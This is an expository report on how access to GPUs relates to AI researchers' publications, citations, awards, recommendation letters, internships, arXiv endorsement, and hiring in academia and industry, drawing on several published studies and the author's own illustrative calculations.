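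Some of the new submissions may come more from AI writing tools than from new research. Sokolov and Kogan report that NeurIPS rejected 178 of 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, after checking them for AI-written text.

ICML accepted about 27% of submissions in both years, so the number of places rises with the number of papers submitted. A rich laboratory that submits 50 more papers does not simply take 50 places from everyone else. Ahmed and Wahed measured something closer to a falling share of a growing total, so "crowding out" is a slightly misleading name for it. A falling share still matters for careers if employers compare candidates, since a student with two papers looks weaker when rivals have four.

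### The rise of Chinese universities

Google had the most affiliations at ICML 2024, with 580, ahead of Tsinghua University with 363, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview*. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* puts Tsinghua first with 859, followed by Peking University with 607 and Google with 550. The next five institutions are in mainland China and Hong Kong. China as a whole has 12,046 and the United States 9,058. These must be counts of authors rather than papers, since China's total alone is more than twice the number of accepted papers. A large team therefore adds more to its institution's total than a small one.

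According to an analysis Xin describes in *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, Tsinghua had 332 papers at ICLR in April 2026, about 6% of the total, and Chinese universities took the top four places. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT each had roughly half as many papers as Tsinghua. Among the 50 institutions with the most papers, those in mainland China accounted for about 44% of the total and American ones for about 32%.

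AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) found that American institutions had about 40% of affiliations on ICLR orals, the roughly 4% of accepted papers chosen for talks, and Chinese institutions had about 30%. On posters, the standard format, Chinese institutions had about 40% and American institutions about 30%.

China leads in papers despite having a much smaller share of the world's AI compute, which shows that a country can publish a great deal without the most chips. This is weaker evidence about individual researchers, because national compute shares include company data centres and China may have more people writing papers. Sanctions can also affect paper counts. In March 2026, the China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding trips to that year's NeurIPS and said it would not recognise papers from the conference in applications for its projects (Yicai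 Global, 2026). NeurIPS had barred submissions from institutions on a US trade blacklist, but later apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and clarified its policy. If the dispute led fewer Chinese researchers to submit papers, China's share at NeurIPS 2026 could fall for reasons unrelated to compute.

### Whether the crowding out has continued

Nobody appears to have repeated Ahmed and Wahed's analysis for the 2020s. Recent rankings usually list only the 50 or 100 most productive institutions, so they do not show whether universities ranked 201 to 500 have fallen further behind. At the top, Chinese universities have overtaken American universities and Google.

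Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top of a ranking of where elite AI researchers work. But some European groups are still growing quickly. The Munich Center for Machine Learning had 38 main-track papers at NeurIPS in 2025 (MCML, 2025) and 94 in 2026 (MCML, 2026). That is about two and a half times as many, at a conference that grew by half, though the centre may also have added members.

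Google's numbers are consistent with companies holding back some of their work. Google had 550 authorships at NeurIPS 2025, which was nearly twice the size of ICML 2024. If it had kept its ICML share, it would have had more than 1,000. But these are two different conferences, and Google's share would also have fallen if its output had stayed flat while Chinese universities published more, so the counts are not enough to establish that Google has become more secretive.

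If companies publish less, academics would gain few extra places, because conferences accept a fairly steady share of submissions. Academics would also learn less about how companies train their models, which would make that work harder to build on. But an academic who works out a method that a company has kept secret can publish it as new.

Students at top universities would probably lose the most papers co-authored with companies, since companies wrote far more papers with them than with anyone else. Students at lower-ranked universities had few such papers, so their publication records would change less.

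## Whether papers that use more compute do better

Ahmed and Wahed measured which institutions gained papers after 2012, but they did not know how many GPUs each paper had used. Two later studies came closer to measuring this by collecting hardware details from the papers themselves. Hao and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 for terms such as "language model", and kept 5,889 papers about foundation models. Their survey of first authors covered papers from 15 conferences and journals. Chen and colleagues studied only language papers (13,921 of them) but did much more to compare similar papers.

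### How many GPUs published papers use

The median paper in Hao and colleagues' collection used four GPUs, and the mean was 46 because a few papers reported very large numbers. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could also use four GPUs. In each year, roughly half or more of the surveyed projects used one to four GPUs. The median project had four people.

Few of these projects trained a large model from scratch. About 49% of the papers mainly ran existing models, 36% fine-tuned or otherwise adapted them, and 13% concerned pre-training. Only the pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs than the others.

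Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language research. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the share using one or two fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, but only 11.7% used nine or more in 2025. Authors mostly moved to newer chips and to machines with four or eight GPUs, and few moved to large clusters. A typical accepted paper therefore needs no more than an ordinary university machine, though papers with more hardware might still do better.

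### Putting a number on a paper's hardware

Chen and colleagues measure each paper's hardware by its *capacity*. They multiply the number of GPUs by the peak speed of one GPU, and if a paper mentions several kinds of GPU, they keep the largest result:

$$\text{capacity} = \max_{\text{GPU types}}\ (\text{number of GPUs} \times \text{peak speed of one GPU})$$

Suppose a team trains a model on four A100s, which run at 312 TFLOP/s each, and tests it on eight older cards that run at 100 TFLOP/s each. The totals are 1,248 and 800 TFLOP/s, and the paper's capacity is the larger, 1,248.

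This measure leaves out time. A team that ran four A100s for an afternoon has the same capacity as one that ran them for 18 days. To find a better measure, Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers for running times, numbers of runs or token counts. They found any of these in only 92, in forms too varied to combine.

Capacity also doesn't reflect how many experiments a group runs. A group with 40 GPUs that runs five experiments at once, each on eight GPUs, may report only eight GPUs. Its main advantage over a group with a single eight-GPU machine is that it can try five times as many ideas before the deadline.

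Only 5,360 of Chen and colleagues' papers (38.5%) name both a recognisable GPU and the number used, and the main estimates rely on these. Chen and colleagues tested whether company involvement, collaboration or the number of institutions predicted which papers reported this information. Once they had accounted for year, conference and topic, these characteristics did very little to predict reporting. That is reassuring about companies, but it does not rule out that authors with very few GPUs, or very many, are less likely to mention them. Authors who pay a company by the token may also report no GPUs, although their experiments can use a great deal of the company's compute.

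Hao and colleagues' survey showed that the compute figures authors do give are often too low. If these errors are random, they make compute look less important than it is, because some heavy users are counted as light users, which raises the light users' average citations.

The estimated gain is too high, rather than too low, if the heaviest users leave out the largest share of their GPUs. For example, if one group used 4 GPUs and another used 400, but they reported 4 and 40, an analyst would credit the second group's extra citations to a tenfold difference in GPUs instead of a hundredfold one. The estimated gain from each tenfold increase would be twice the real gain.

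### Citations

Researchers often use the number of times later papers cite a paper as a rough measure of its influence. Hao and colleagues found that citations were only modestly related to the number of GPUs and more strongly related to the GPUs' total speed. They compared average citations across institutions, and they acknowledge that resources, reputation and professional networks probably contribute to the relationship.

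Citation counts also depend on a paper's age. Hao and colleagues counted citations up to 11 March 2025, so papers presented at NeurIPS in December 2024 had only three months to collect them. Foundation-model papers rose from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024, so most of the collection was recent. The median paper had 8 citations and the mean was 40. Because citations were so skewed, a few highly cited papers can determine which institutions look influential.

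Chen and colleagues avoided much of this by limiting their citation analysis to papers from 2020 to 2023 and comparing papers of the same age. In each of those years, the fifth of papers with the most capacity accounted for 83.9% to 89.9% of total capacity but only 27% to 32% of citations. On average, these papers had roughly 21 to 36 times as much capacity as the other four-fifths and 1.5 to 1.9 times as many citations.

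The contrast is weak evidence that compute matters little. Even if GPUs helped a lot, nobody would expect 20 times the hardware to bring 20 times the citations. The top fifth's share of capacity is probably also too high, because Chen and colleagues assumed that a paper used one GPU if it named a type of GPU without giving a number. A paper that used eight A100s but reported only "A100 GPUs" is therefore counted as having an eighth of its true capacity.

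Of the papers in the same top fifth, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth at their conference that year, compared with 9.1% of the rest. They were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to be highly cited, and this ratio stayed between 1.5 and 2.1 when Chen and colleagues used other cutoffs. However, more than two-thirds of highly cited papers came from outside the top fifth. In a group of 1,000 papers, 29 of the 200 with the most capacity would be highly cited, as would 73 of the other 800.

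### From 4 GPUs to 400

Papers with more capacity also differ in topic and team size, which affect citations too. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each paper a citation rank from 0 to 100 among papers of the same year and topic, using 29 topics. They then estimated how the rank changed with capacity among 2,194 papers, holding constant the conference, the number of authors and the number of organisations involved.

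Ten times the capacity went with a rank 3.52 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from about 1.3 to 5.8 points. Going from 4 GPUs to 400 of the same type is a hundredfold increase, or two tenfold steps:

$$3.52 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{400}{4}\right) = 3.52 \times 2 \approx 7\ \text{points}$$

A paper at the 50th percentile of its field would move to the 57th. The extra hardware, about 99 machines with four A100s each, would cost about $8.4 million at the late-2024 price of $85,000 per machine. A more realistic upgrade, from four A100s to eight H100s, raises capacity about sixfold, and the predicted gain is just under 3 percentile points.

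The 7-point estimate is also an extrapolation. 95% of the papers used less than about a twentieth of the capacity of 400 A100s, so the estimate for a cluster that size depends on very few papers and on the assumption that every tenfold increase brings the same gain. When Chen and colleagues separated the number of GPUs from their generation, ten times as many GPUs was associated with 4.57 more points, which would make the gain about 9 points. Using chips of the A100's generation or newer was associated with a further 4.16 points.

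Other ways of measuring citations give quite different results. OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, ranks each paper against others in a field that OpenAlex defines. On that ranking, ten times the capacity was associated with an increase of only 1.26 points, and the margin of error includes zero. Tenfold capacity was associated with about 19% more citations in a calculation that reduces the influence of very large citation counts, and so mostly reflects ordinary papers. It was associated with 61% more in a calculation based on total citations, which a few famous papers dominate.

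The gap between 19% and 61% suggests that compute is linked more to a better chance of a hit than to extra citations for the typical paper. A tenfold increase in compute also raised the chance of reaching the most-cited tenth by 3.84 percentage points, which is large relative to the average chance of about 10%, but it barely moved a typical paper's rank.

None of these estimates shows that using more GPUs caused papers to be cited more. Famous authors tend to have more GPUs, and people cite famous authors. Chen and colleagues tested this on 2,077 papers by also holding constant the authors' earlier citations, the team's experience and how often people cite the institution's work. The estimate fell from 3.13 points to 2.74, so the differences in reputation they could measure explained about an eighth of the original estimate. Talent and good supervision are harder to measure and may explain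 more.

Some of these adjustments may remove part of the effect they are meant to isolate. An author's earlier citations, for example, may partly come from earlier access to GPUs. Ranking papers within a topic causes a similar problem. A group that can work on large language models only because it has the hardware gains a much larger audience than it would have had for a paper on sentence structure. The estimate excludes this advantage because the ranking compares the group's paper only with others on the same topic.

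### Why compute explains so little

Chen and colleagues also emphasize that adding capacity to the calculation raised its R-squared by 0.0042. R-squared is the share of the differences between papers that a calculation accounts for, so capacity accounts for about 0.4% of the differences in citation rank. Conference, topic, team size and the other basic characteristics together account for only about 9%, so most of what makes one paper more cited than another is not in the data.

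A small R-squared means that nobody could accurately predict a paper's citations from its GPUs. It doesn't measure how much more compute would help a paper, because it also depends on how many papers differ in compute and on how much else varies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large cluster reliably adds 7 points to a paper's citation rank, and that ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If half the papers had such a cluster, the R-squared would be about 0.015. If one paper in a hundred had it, the R-squared would be about 0.0006, even though each paper with a cluster would still gain 7 points.

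The 3.52 points are therefore more useful for deciding whether to seek more hardware, and the R-squared for deciding whether to judge a paper by its hardware. Both are modest, but they could understate the real relationship between compute and citations because capacity doesn't account for time or the number of experiments.

### Awards

In Chen and colleagues' analysis of conference awards, 111 of the 5,357 papers (about 2%) won one. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the top fifth by capacity won between 20% and 33% of the awards, which ranges from no advantage to a considerable one. Over the whole period to 2025, the relationship between total capacity and awards fell just short of statistical significance.

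The number of GPUs was a better predictor. Papers that used ten times as many GPUs had 1.71 times the odds of an award, which would raise a 2% chance to about 3.5%. The margin of error is about 2.5% to 5%. Newer chips made no detectable difference when the number of GPUs was held constant. There were so few awards that a handful of different decisions could noticeably change these results.

The 2026 CVPR awards are mixed evidence on whether papers that use more compute do better. Nearly all the winning papers came from companies or collaborations with them, according to mlhonk, and the best paper award went to a team from Google DeepMind, University College London and Oxford. But Leiphone's *CVPR 开幕式* (2026) describes an honourable mention in the student category for a paper led by undergraduates at Guangdong University of Technology, who ran their experiments on old Titan graphics cards.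 Their method edits images in a single step and needs no training, which helps explain why these cards could be enough. Company teams also have experienced engineers and large datasets, so their awards are not clear evidence about the effect of GPUs.

### Comparing only the papers that got in

Almost every paper in both studies had already been accepted. If reviewers favour large experiments, a paper with a small one has to be better in other ways to be accepted. The accepted low-compute papers would then be unusually good, and comparing them with accepted high-compute papers would understate how much compute helped.

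Imagine 100 submissions from groups with small machines and 100 from groups with large ones. In each set, the ideas score from 1 to 5, with 20 papers at each score. A large machine adds one point because it allows more convincing experiments. Reviewers accept every paper with a total of at least 5, and each point would eventually bring a published paper 10 citations.

| | Small machines | Large machines |
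|---|---|---|
| Average citations if reviewers accepted every paper | 30 | 40 |
| Papers accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Average citations of accepted papers | 50 | 55 |
| Total citations of accepted papers | 1,000 | 2,200 |

The large machine adds 10 citations to every paper, but the accepted papers differ by only 5, because the groups with small machines got in only with their best ideas. An analyst who had data only on accepted papers would conclude that compute makes little difference. But the groups with large machines had twice as many papers accepted and received more than twice as many citations, and a list of publications shows both the number of papers and how well each one did.

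How much of the benefit of compute is hidden depends on how much reviewers reward it. If they ignored compute, the accepted papers would differ by the full 10 citations. If they held well-equipped groups to a higher standard, comparing accepted papers would exaggerate the benefit.

Chen and colleagues made a partial check using 9,917 papers from Findings, where the language conferences publish papers that did not make the main programme. Ten times the computing capacity was associated with a citation rank 4.6 points higher in Findings and 3.5 points higher in the main programme, a difference that could be due to chance. The relationship is therefore not limited to the most selective tier.

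But this check compares Findings papers only with each other and main-programme papers only with each other, even when it combines the two sets, so it leaves out any effect of compute on which tier a paper reaches. Among papers that gave a number, the median was two GPUs for Findings and four for the main programme. This fits with hardware helping papers into the higher tier, though the two groups may also differ in topic and institution. The check also doesn't cover papers that reviewers rejected outright, since Findings papers have passed review too.

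### Evidence from rejected papers

Hao and colleagues collected 613 rejected or withdrawn foundation-model papers from ICLR, which publishes its rejections. Nearly all were from 2024. On average, these papers used fewer GPUs, with less total speed, and had fewer authors than the accepted papers. But the distributions were very similar, so the typical rejected paper looked much like the typical accepted one.

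Average GPU counts are a poor guide here because one paper can shift them a lot. If 100 papers report their GPUs and one of them used 1,000, that paper alone adds about 10 to the average. If rejected papers reported GPUs at the same rate as the whole collection (16.5%), only about 100 of them gave a usable figure. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference in acceptance rates.

Hao and colleagues also removed rejected papers that later appeared under the same title at another of the eight conferences. The remaining rejected papers are probably weaker than ICLR's usual rejections, which should have made any difference in compute easier to see.

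They nevertheless state in their introduction that greater access to GPUs is associated with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, and conclude that it makes publication at leading venues more likely. The rejected papers in their data all come from one conference, and they warn elsewhere that the sample is too small to generalise from. The ICLR comparison is consistent with either a modest advantage for well-equipped groups or no advantage.

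CVPR has much better data. Its compulsory form covered every submission, so the answers do not depend on who chose to mention GPUs in the paper, although authors could opt out. CVPR (2026) accepted 4,089 of 16,092 submissions, so about 12,000 were not accepted, some 20 times as many as Hao and colleagues had.

With 16,000 papers, even a small difference in acceptance rates would be highly statistically significant, so the strong correlation mlhonk reported between acceptance and the number of GPUs could reflect a small difference. Companies and rich universities also have advantages other than GPUs. Still, mlhonk's data deserve more weight than the ICLR comparison because they are larger and more complete, and they suggest an effect on acceptance that studies of accepted papers would mostly miss.

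mlhonk explains the correlation by the number of experiments rather than the size of the models. A group with a lot of hardware might submit a paper with a four-GPU experiment that was the best of 30 attempts, while a group with less hardware submits the best of six. Both papers would have the same capacity in Chen and colleagues' data.

Even CVPR's form covers only projects that reached submission. Suppose the groups with small machines in the invented example also abandon 30 of every 100 projects because they cannot run the experiments, and they drop good and bad ideas at the same rate. They would submit 70 papers, and reviewers would accept 14 instead of 20. The average accepted paper would still have 50 citations, so a study comparing accepted papers would find the same gap as before. To count the six missing papers, researchers would have to follow people or institutions instead of papers,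 preferably before and after their access to compute changed.

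## Recommendation letters, internships and industry co-authors

A publication list doesn't show who wrote the code or what a student did when the experiments failed, so admissions and hiring committees ask people who know. A letter of recommendation is a confidential page or two that the writer sends directly to the committee. An employee's referral is usually much shorter.

The most useful recommendation letters come from people who have watched the applicant do research. A supervisor or an internship host can explain which part of a paper was the student's own, while a lecturer can usually report only a grade. *Advice to Graduate School Recommendation Letter Writers* (2008), a guide by a computer scientist at Brown University, calls such lecturers' letters effectively useless and mentions that Carnegie Mellon had a label for them, "did well in class".

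### How readers weigh a letter

The Brown computer scientist describes spending six or seven minutes on the first reading of each application, which left about one minute per letter. Promising applicants got half an hour or more. The reader also has to judge the letter's writer, and praise from a stranger is hard to interpret, so the guide advises professors at lesser-known universities to list where their earlier students went. After one letter praised research no harder than the work Brown set its first-year undergraduates, its reader became unwilling to admit anyone from that college until its programme improved.

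Barron, Bezanson and colleagues (2024), in *On the Use of Letters of Recommendation*, write that committees in astronomy often give "outsized weight" to letters from prominent scientists or from people the readers know. They also cite an old psychology result that shows how much a letter depends on its writer. Two letters by one person about different applicants agreed more than two people's letters about the same applicant. But *Recommendation Letters*, another professor's advice to students, treats a famous name as a bonus on top of detailed knowledge of the student's work, and warns that a letter without such detail can do harm.

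All of these are the opinions of people who write and read letters. *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (2017) used actual decisions, training software on three years of a computer science department's admissions data to predict whom the graduate chair would admit. The inputs included the length of the letters, which the researchers added after asking the committee what mattered. They also found that letters using only words about teaching were less useful.

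### Co-authors and faculty jobs

In the United States, the most prestigious fifth of universities trained about 80% of the faculty at PhD-granting institutions, according to a finding cited in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues, 2025). Sorting by prestige starts early. *Forecasting Success of Computer Science Professors and Students* (2023) reports that the rank of a student's undergraduate university was the best predictor of whether they went on to a leading one.

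Researchers often measure a department's prestige by where its graduates get jobs, so a department ranks high if other high-ranking departments hire its PhDs. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016) measured prestige this way, using the careers of 5,032 professors. Because this measure is based on hiring, it naturally predicts hiring, and the more interesting question is whether anything else does.

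Barnes and colleagues tested co-authorship. They listed 5,670 computer science professors at 178 US departments and linked any two who had written a paper together. They then measured how close each person was to everyone else in the network:

$$\text{closeness} = \frac{\text{number of other people}}{\text{sum of the distances to them}}$$

A direct co-author is at distance 1 and a co-author's co-author at distance 2. Someone four steps from the average colleague has a closeness of 0.25. Professors at top departments were much closer to the rest of the field than professors at low-ranked ones.

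For 2,041 professors whose first paper appeared in 2010 or later, the team rebuilt the network as it stood five years after that paper, roughly the end of the PhD. The rank of the PhD university was the best predictor of where the professors now worked. Closeness in the network also helped predict this, with a bit less than half the weight, and so did the number of co-authors. Two students from the same department could therefore expect somewhat different jobs if they had written papers with different people.

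The result may overstate how much co-authors help in a job search. A student who published late in the PhD might have had a faculty job five years later, so the network could include papers written with new colleagues at the department that hired them. The data also cover only people who became professors at these departments, and leave out co-authors at companies. Barnes and colleagues simulated adding one link between a student from a lower-ranked university and a professor at a top one, and predicted a better job for the student. This assumes that the link itself brings the benefit, but strong students may simply attract well-connected co-authors.

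### Separating GPUs from supervisors

None of these studies recorded how many GPUs anyone had, so the connection between compute and recommendations is an inference, though a plausible one. A group with many GPUs can run larger projects, which need more people, so a new student soon has several co-authors. The professor who won the money for the hardware is often well known and will write the student's main letter.

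These advantages come together, so their effects are hard to separate even with good data. In an invented example, a researcher has records of 200 students. Ninety have plenty of GPUs and a famous supervisor, and 60% of them get the job they want. Another 90 have neither, and 30% of them get the job they want. Only the other 20 students help separate the two causes, since ten have only the GPUs and ten have only the supervisor. If five of the ten with GPUs get the job and four of the ten with the supervisor do, compute looks slightly more important, but one different hiring decision would make the groups equal.

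A professor with 25 students may know little about how each one works. The postdoc who supervises a student every day knows much more, but committees generally give a postdoc's letter less weight, so students often ask the professor to sign a joint letter.

A letter can also help a student who lacked GPUs by explaining the circumstances. The Brown guide tells supervisors to describe what the student contributed, whether the work succeeded, and why unfinished work is likely to succeed. A supervisor could write that a student designed a careful experiment and then ran out of hardware. In AI, slow GPUs can keep a student from finishing a paper in time. Barron and colleagues complain that a student who finishes in time gets a huge boost, while one who doesn't has little to show. They want to go further and let applicants submit a portfolio of posters, code or unfinished papers, with a short statement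 from a mentor about each highlighted item.

### Internships as a loan of compute

A research intern typically spends about three months on one project with a host, an employee who proposed the project or agreed to supervise it. Hosts look for students whose papers match the project, and an academic supervisor who knows the host can suggest a student.

If the company lent an intern eight H100s for 12 weeks (a hypothetical number of GPUs), the intern could train Pythia-1B about 21 times, based on the benchmark figures given earlier. A student with four A100s at home could train it four times in the same period. Renting the eight H100s at October's price would cost about $44,000. The intern would also get help from engineers, and perhaps a paper and someone to write a recommendation letter.

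Interns lose access to the company's GPUs when the internship ends. An intern who leaves in August and submits to ICLR in September gets the reviews in November. If a reviewer asks for another large experiment, the host, as a co-author, may be able to run it, provided that the company has not moved the host to other work.

The company usually keeps the code, data and trained models unless it releases them, so the student may be unable to continue the project at university. It also normally has to approve the paper. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) lists publication committees among the ways companies control their researchers' work, and notes that firms sometimes block finished papers. An intern whose paper is blocked leaves with experience and a referee but no publication.

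A letter from an internship host is valuable if it describes research. The Brown guide warns that letters from industry often lack substance and say too much about teamwork, but it makes an exception for writers who did academic research with the student. A host who publishes at the main conferences can write much the same letter as a professor, and the committee may know the host's work.

Companies choose interns partly for the papers they already have, so the computing power they lend probably goes most often to students who already had good access to it. Ahmed and Wahed's figures on papers that companies wrote with top universities fit this, though most of those papers may not have come from internships. This selection also makes it hard to measure how an internship affects a career, because only companies have records of the applicants they almost chose, who could be compared with the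 interns.

### Professors with a company job

Yue's study comes closer to isolating what a company adds. It covers 3,965 AI researchers who listed both a university and a company on the same paper. Yue compared papers that the same researcher wrote in the same year with university teams and with company teams, so the researcher's talent, reputation and interests were the same for both sets of papers.

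Most of the apparent citation advantage of company papers disappears when each researcher's papers are compared only with their own. At the leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations in five years, about 200% more than the 38 for other papers. Among papers by researchers who held university and company posts at the same time, the gap was about 70%. When Yue compared papers by the same researcher in the same year and allowed for the university and the co-authors' experience, the gap was between 12% and 44%, depending on the method. These last figures use citations relative to the average for the paper's field and year.

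The 12% comes from a calculation that mostly reflects ordinary papers, and the 44% from one that gives more weight to highly cited papers. Company papers were also 3.1 percentage points more likely to be among the most cited 5%, where the average probability was 5.8%. So companies seem to help most with producing highly cited papers, much as Chen and colleagues found for GPUs.

Both estimates compare papers with only company affiliations to papers with no company affiliations, and just 5% of the papers in the sample were entirely from companies. If the effect is proportional, a paper with a third of its affiliations from a company would get roughly 4% to 13% more citations. That range is more relevant to a student with one company co-author.

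Yue explains the gain by arguing that companies steer researchers towards topics useful to the business but also provide resources, and that in AI the benefit of the resources outweighs the steering. The steering is visible in the data, where papers with full company involvement were about half as likely to be on medicine. To test the role of resources, Yue used the number of papers the company published that year as a stand-in. For a company with 126 more papers, the citation advantage was about 19 percentage points larger, which made it more than twice as large.

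Yue acknowledges that the data cannot show which resources matter, and suggests computing, datasets, skilled engineers and interesting practical problems as possibilities. The number of papers measures all of these at once. It also reflects the company's fame and how many colleagues might cite the work, either of which could raise citations without improving the research.

Differences in computing power might be large enough to explain Yue's lower estimate of 12%. Chen and colleagues found about 19% more citations for papers with ten times the computing capacity, in a calculation that also reflects ordinary papers. Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams with company authors had about five times the hardware of others. If both findings hold, papers with company authors would get about 13% more citations, close to Yue's estimate. But the match is weak evidence, because Chen and colleagues'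 figure may include the benefits of talent and fame. Yue's citation data also cover only papers published before 2018, when a typical experiment needed far less hardware, so compute may matter more to company papers now. Comparing company papers that used few GPUs with those that used many would be a better test.

Another reason for caution is that professors may take their most promising ideas to the company, or the ideas that need the most GPUs. Yue therefore calls the main estimate a "conditional correlation" and not a causal effect. When Yue looked only at papers with at least one previous collaborator, where the team had probably formed before the idea, the 12% estimate fell only slightly, to about 11%.

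The researchers in the study are also senior, and half had published their first paper by 2002. Nobody has shown that their students benefit equally. A student whose supervisor works part-time at a company may get a referral there, but not necessarily access to its GPUs. The AI researchers Yue talked to suggested that professors who hold both posts keep their university and company projects carefully separate.

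### Getting a first preprint onto arXiv

Posting a first preprint can also require someone to vouch for the author. Most AI researchers post on arXiv, a free online archive that requires newcomers to have an endorsement before their first paper in a subject. An email address at a known university used to be enough. After a rise in fraudulent and machine-written submissions, arXiv announced in its *latest news* that this would no longer be enough from 21 January 2026.

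A newcomer now generally needs an endorsement from an author with several recent papers in the subject. The endorser should know the newcomer or look at the paper, and should check that the paper belongs in that subject, but does not have to check that it is correct. Hiring committees never see the endorsement.

Students in established groups rarely have to search for an arXiv endorser, because their supervisor can endorse them or submit the paper. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement*, authors may get automatic endorsement if they have a university email address and a co-author has already submitted one of their papers.

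People working alone have to ask strangers for arXiv endorsements. Monperrus receives many such requests, and more since the spread of generative AI, but endorses only people who pass three checks, starting with a verified LinkedIn profile. In an *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argued that arXiv's endorsement rule discriminates against outsiders, and reported that arXiv refused to make an exception after the researcher disclosed a disability. The letter gives only the researcher's side of the exchange.

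The rule does not involve compute, but the people it excludes often have neither a co-author nor a university cluster. They can still post the paper on their own website or submit it to a conference.

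## Hiring, promotion and moves to industry

### PhD admission

PhD programmes in computing turn down most applications. In its 2025 survey, the Computing Research Association counted 47,267 applications to 125 departments in the United States and Canada, and 5,955 offers from 141 departments. That is roughly one offer for every eight applications, but most people apply to several departments, so their chance of getting in somewhere is higher. At the 63 departments that reported every year, applications rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, though some of that rise may come from people applying to more places. The number of new computer science PhD students at these departments fell from a peak of 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025.

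Graduate admissions committees rely on grades, statements, letters and, in AI, often papers. Few undergraduates own anything more powerful than a gaming card, so computing power matters at this stage mainly through the laboratory a student joins. A student at a college with no well-equipped group can still run a small study, but has to find the idea and the supervision alone. Nobody appears to have measured how much access to GPUs affects an applicant's chances, and supervision probably matters more.

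Admission also determines students' later access to hardware, since a student who joins a department with a good cluster can use it for the whole PhD.

### What a paper is worth to a company

ICLR publishes its rejected papers along with the reviewers' scores, so researchers can estimate how one acceptance affects a career. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used the job histories on online profiles to follow about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Accepted authors differed from rejected ones even before the decision. For example, they were more likely to work at a large technology company. The team therefore gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in their reviewers' scores, age, earlier papers and earlier jobs, and compared how the two groups' careers changed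 after the decision.

Among authors who did not yet work at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft, having a paper accepted raised the probability of working at one of them by 4.4 percentage points on average over the next three years. For students and postdocs, the increase was 5.7 points. Both effects are large, since only about 4% of all rejected authors made such a move.

The comparison is more believable because acceptance depends partly on luck. NeurIPS found in a 2014 experiment that about 60% of accepted papers would have failed a second review under a different editor. But the match is imperfect, because accepted papers still scored about 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale after the reweighting, and editors may have noticed strengths that the scores missed.

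Companies also recruit at conferences. Students and postdocs with an accepted paper were about one percentage point more likely to join one of ICLR's smaller sponsors within a year. There was no such increase at companies that had sponsored ICLR only in the year before or after, so some of the benefit of acceptance probably comes from meeting recruiters in person.

These estimates give a rough idea of how much compute helps in a job search. If better hardware raised a student's chance of acceptance from 30% to 40% (invented figures), the student's chance of a job at one of the six companies would rise by 0.1 × 5.7, or about 0.6 percentage points. Most students submit many papers, but the estimate covers only a person's first submission to ICLR, and later acceptances may add less.

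### What companies ask for

Of twelve research job advertisements sampled from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least six mention publications and at least six mention experience with large models or the systems that train them. Three, all from Google, mention both, and three from OpenAI mention neither. The sample is small, most of the advertisements are undated, and companies also judge people by interviews and referrals.

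Google is the strictest about papers. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Language, DeepMind* (2026), posted in April, lists at least one submitted paper as a minimum qualification. Submission to a public repository counts, so a preprint would be enough. For another team, Google prefers candidates with first- or last-author papers at top venues who have also trained language models.

In *Research Scientist*, OpenAI looks for a record of new ideas, shown by "first author publications or projects". For people finishing a PhD, it also accepts open-source work and significant technical contributions. Accepting work other than papers helps people whose papers reviewers rejected because their experiments were too small, although an impressive project may also need GPUs.

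Experience of training at scale matters most for pre-training jobs. For its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* job, Anthropic wants familiarity with large-scale machine learning and does not mention papers. The job pays $340,000 to $425,000, and one sample project is to spread training over thousands of GPUs. For a job in alignment, which aims to make models behave as intended, OpenAI looks for hands-on experience of training, evaluating or debugging large models. Google DeepMind prefers pre-training experience for its language post.

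Most university researchers cannot get this experience at work. Khandelwal and colleagues' survey showed that few of them pre-train models, and many use clusters that cannot spread one job over several machines. A student in that position has never had to keep a run going when one machine out of a hundred fails, and cannot learn how to do so from a paper. The usual alternatives are internships and open-source projects. A small group can do some of Anthropic's other sample projects, such as comparing how efficiently different model designs use compute.

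### Faculty jobs

Papers on AI seem to lead more often to jobs at companies than to professorships. Miserocchi and colleagues found that each additional AI paper a PhD student published before graduation was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance of starting at one of the six large companies, a relative increase of 9%. PhD graduates with AI papers were less likely than others to start on the tenure track, while papers in other areas of computer science were associated with academic jobs. People with AI papers may have better offers elsewhere, so this need not mean that universities value those papers less.

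In the ICLR comparison, an acceptance made female students and postdocs about seven percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track job one to two years later, but did not lastingly raise their chance of working at a large company. For men, it lastingly raised the chance of working at a large company but not of holding a tenure-track job. This part of the study included only 728 women, so the figures for them are imprecise. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest that universities' efforts to hire more women may explain the difference.

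If a faculty candidate's research plan needs large experiments, the university usually funds them through a start-up package, a one-off sum that a new professor can spend on equipment, students and travel during the first few years. In AI, the package may include GPUs, either as money for a machine or as priority on the university's cluster.

Suppose a university offers a professor $600,000 and each PhD student costs $100,000 a year (both figures are invented). If the professor buys a machine with eight H100s for $250,000, the remaining $350,000 pays for two students for less than two years. At a university with a good shared cluster, the professor could spend the whole sum on students and keep both for three years. The same package is therefore worth much more at a university that already has GPUs.

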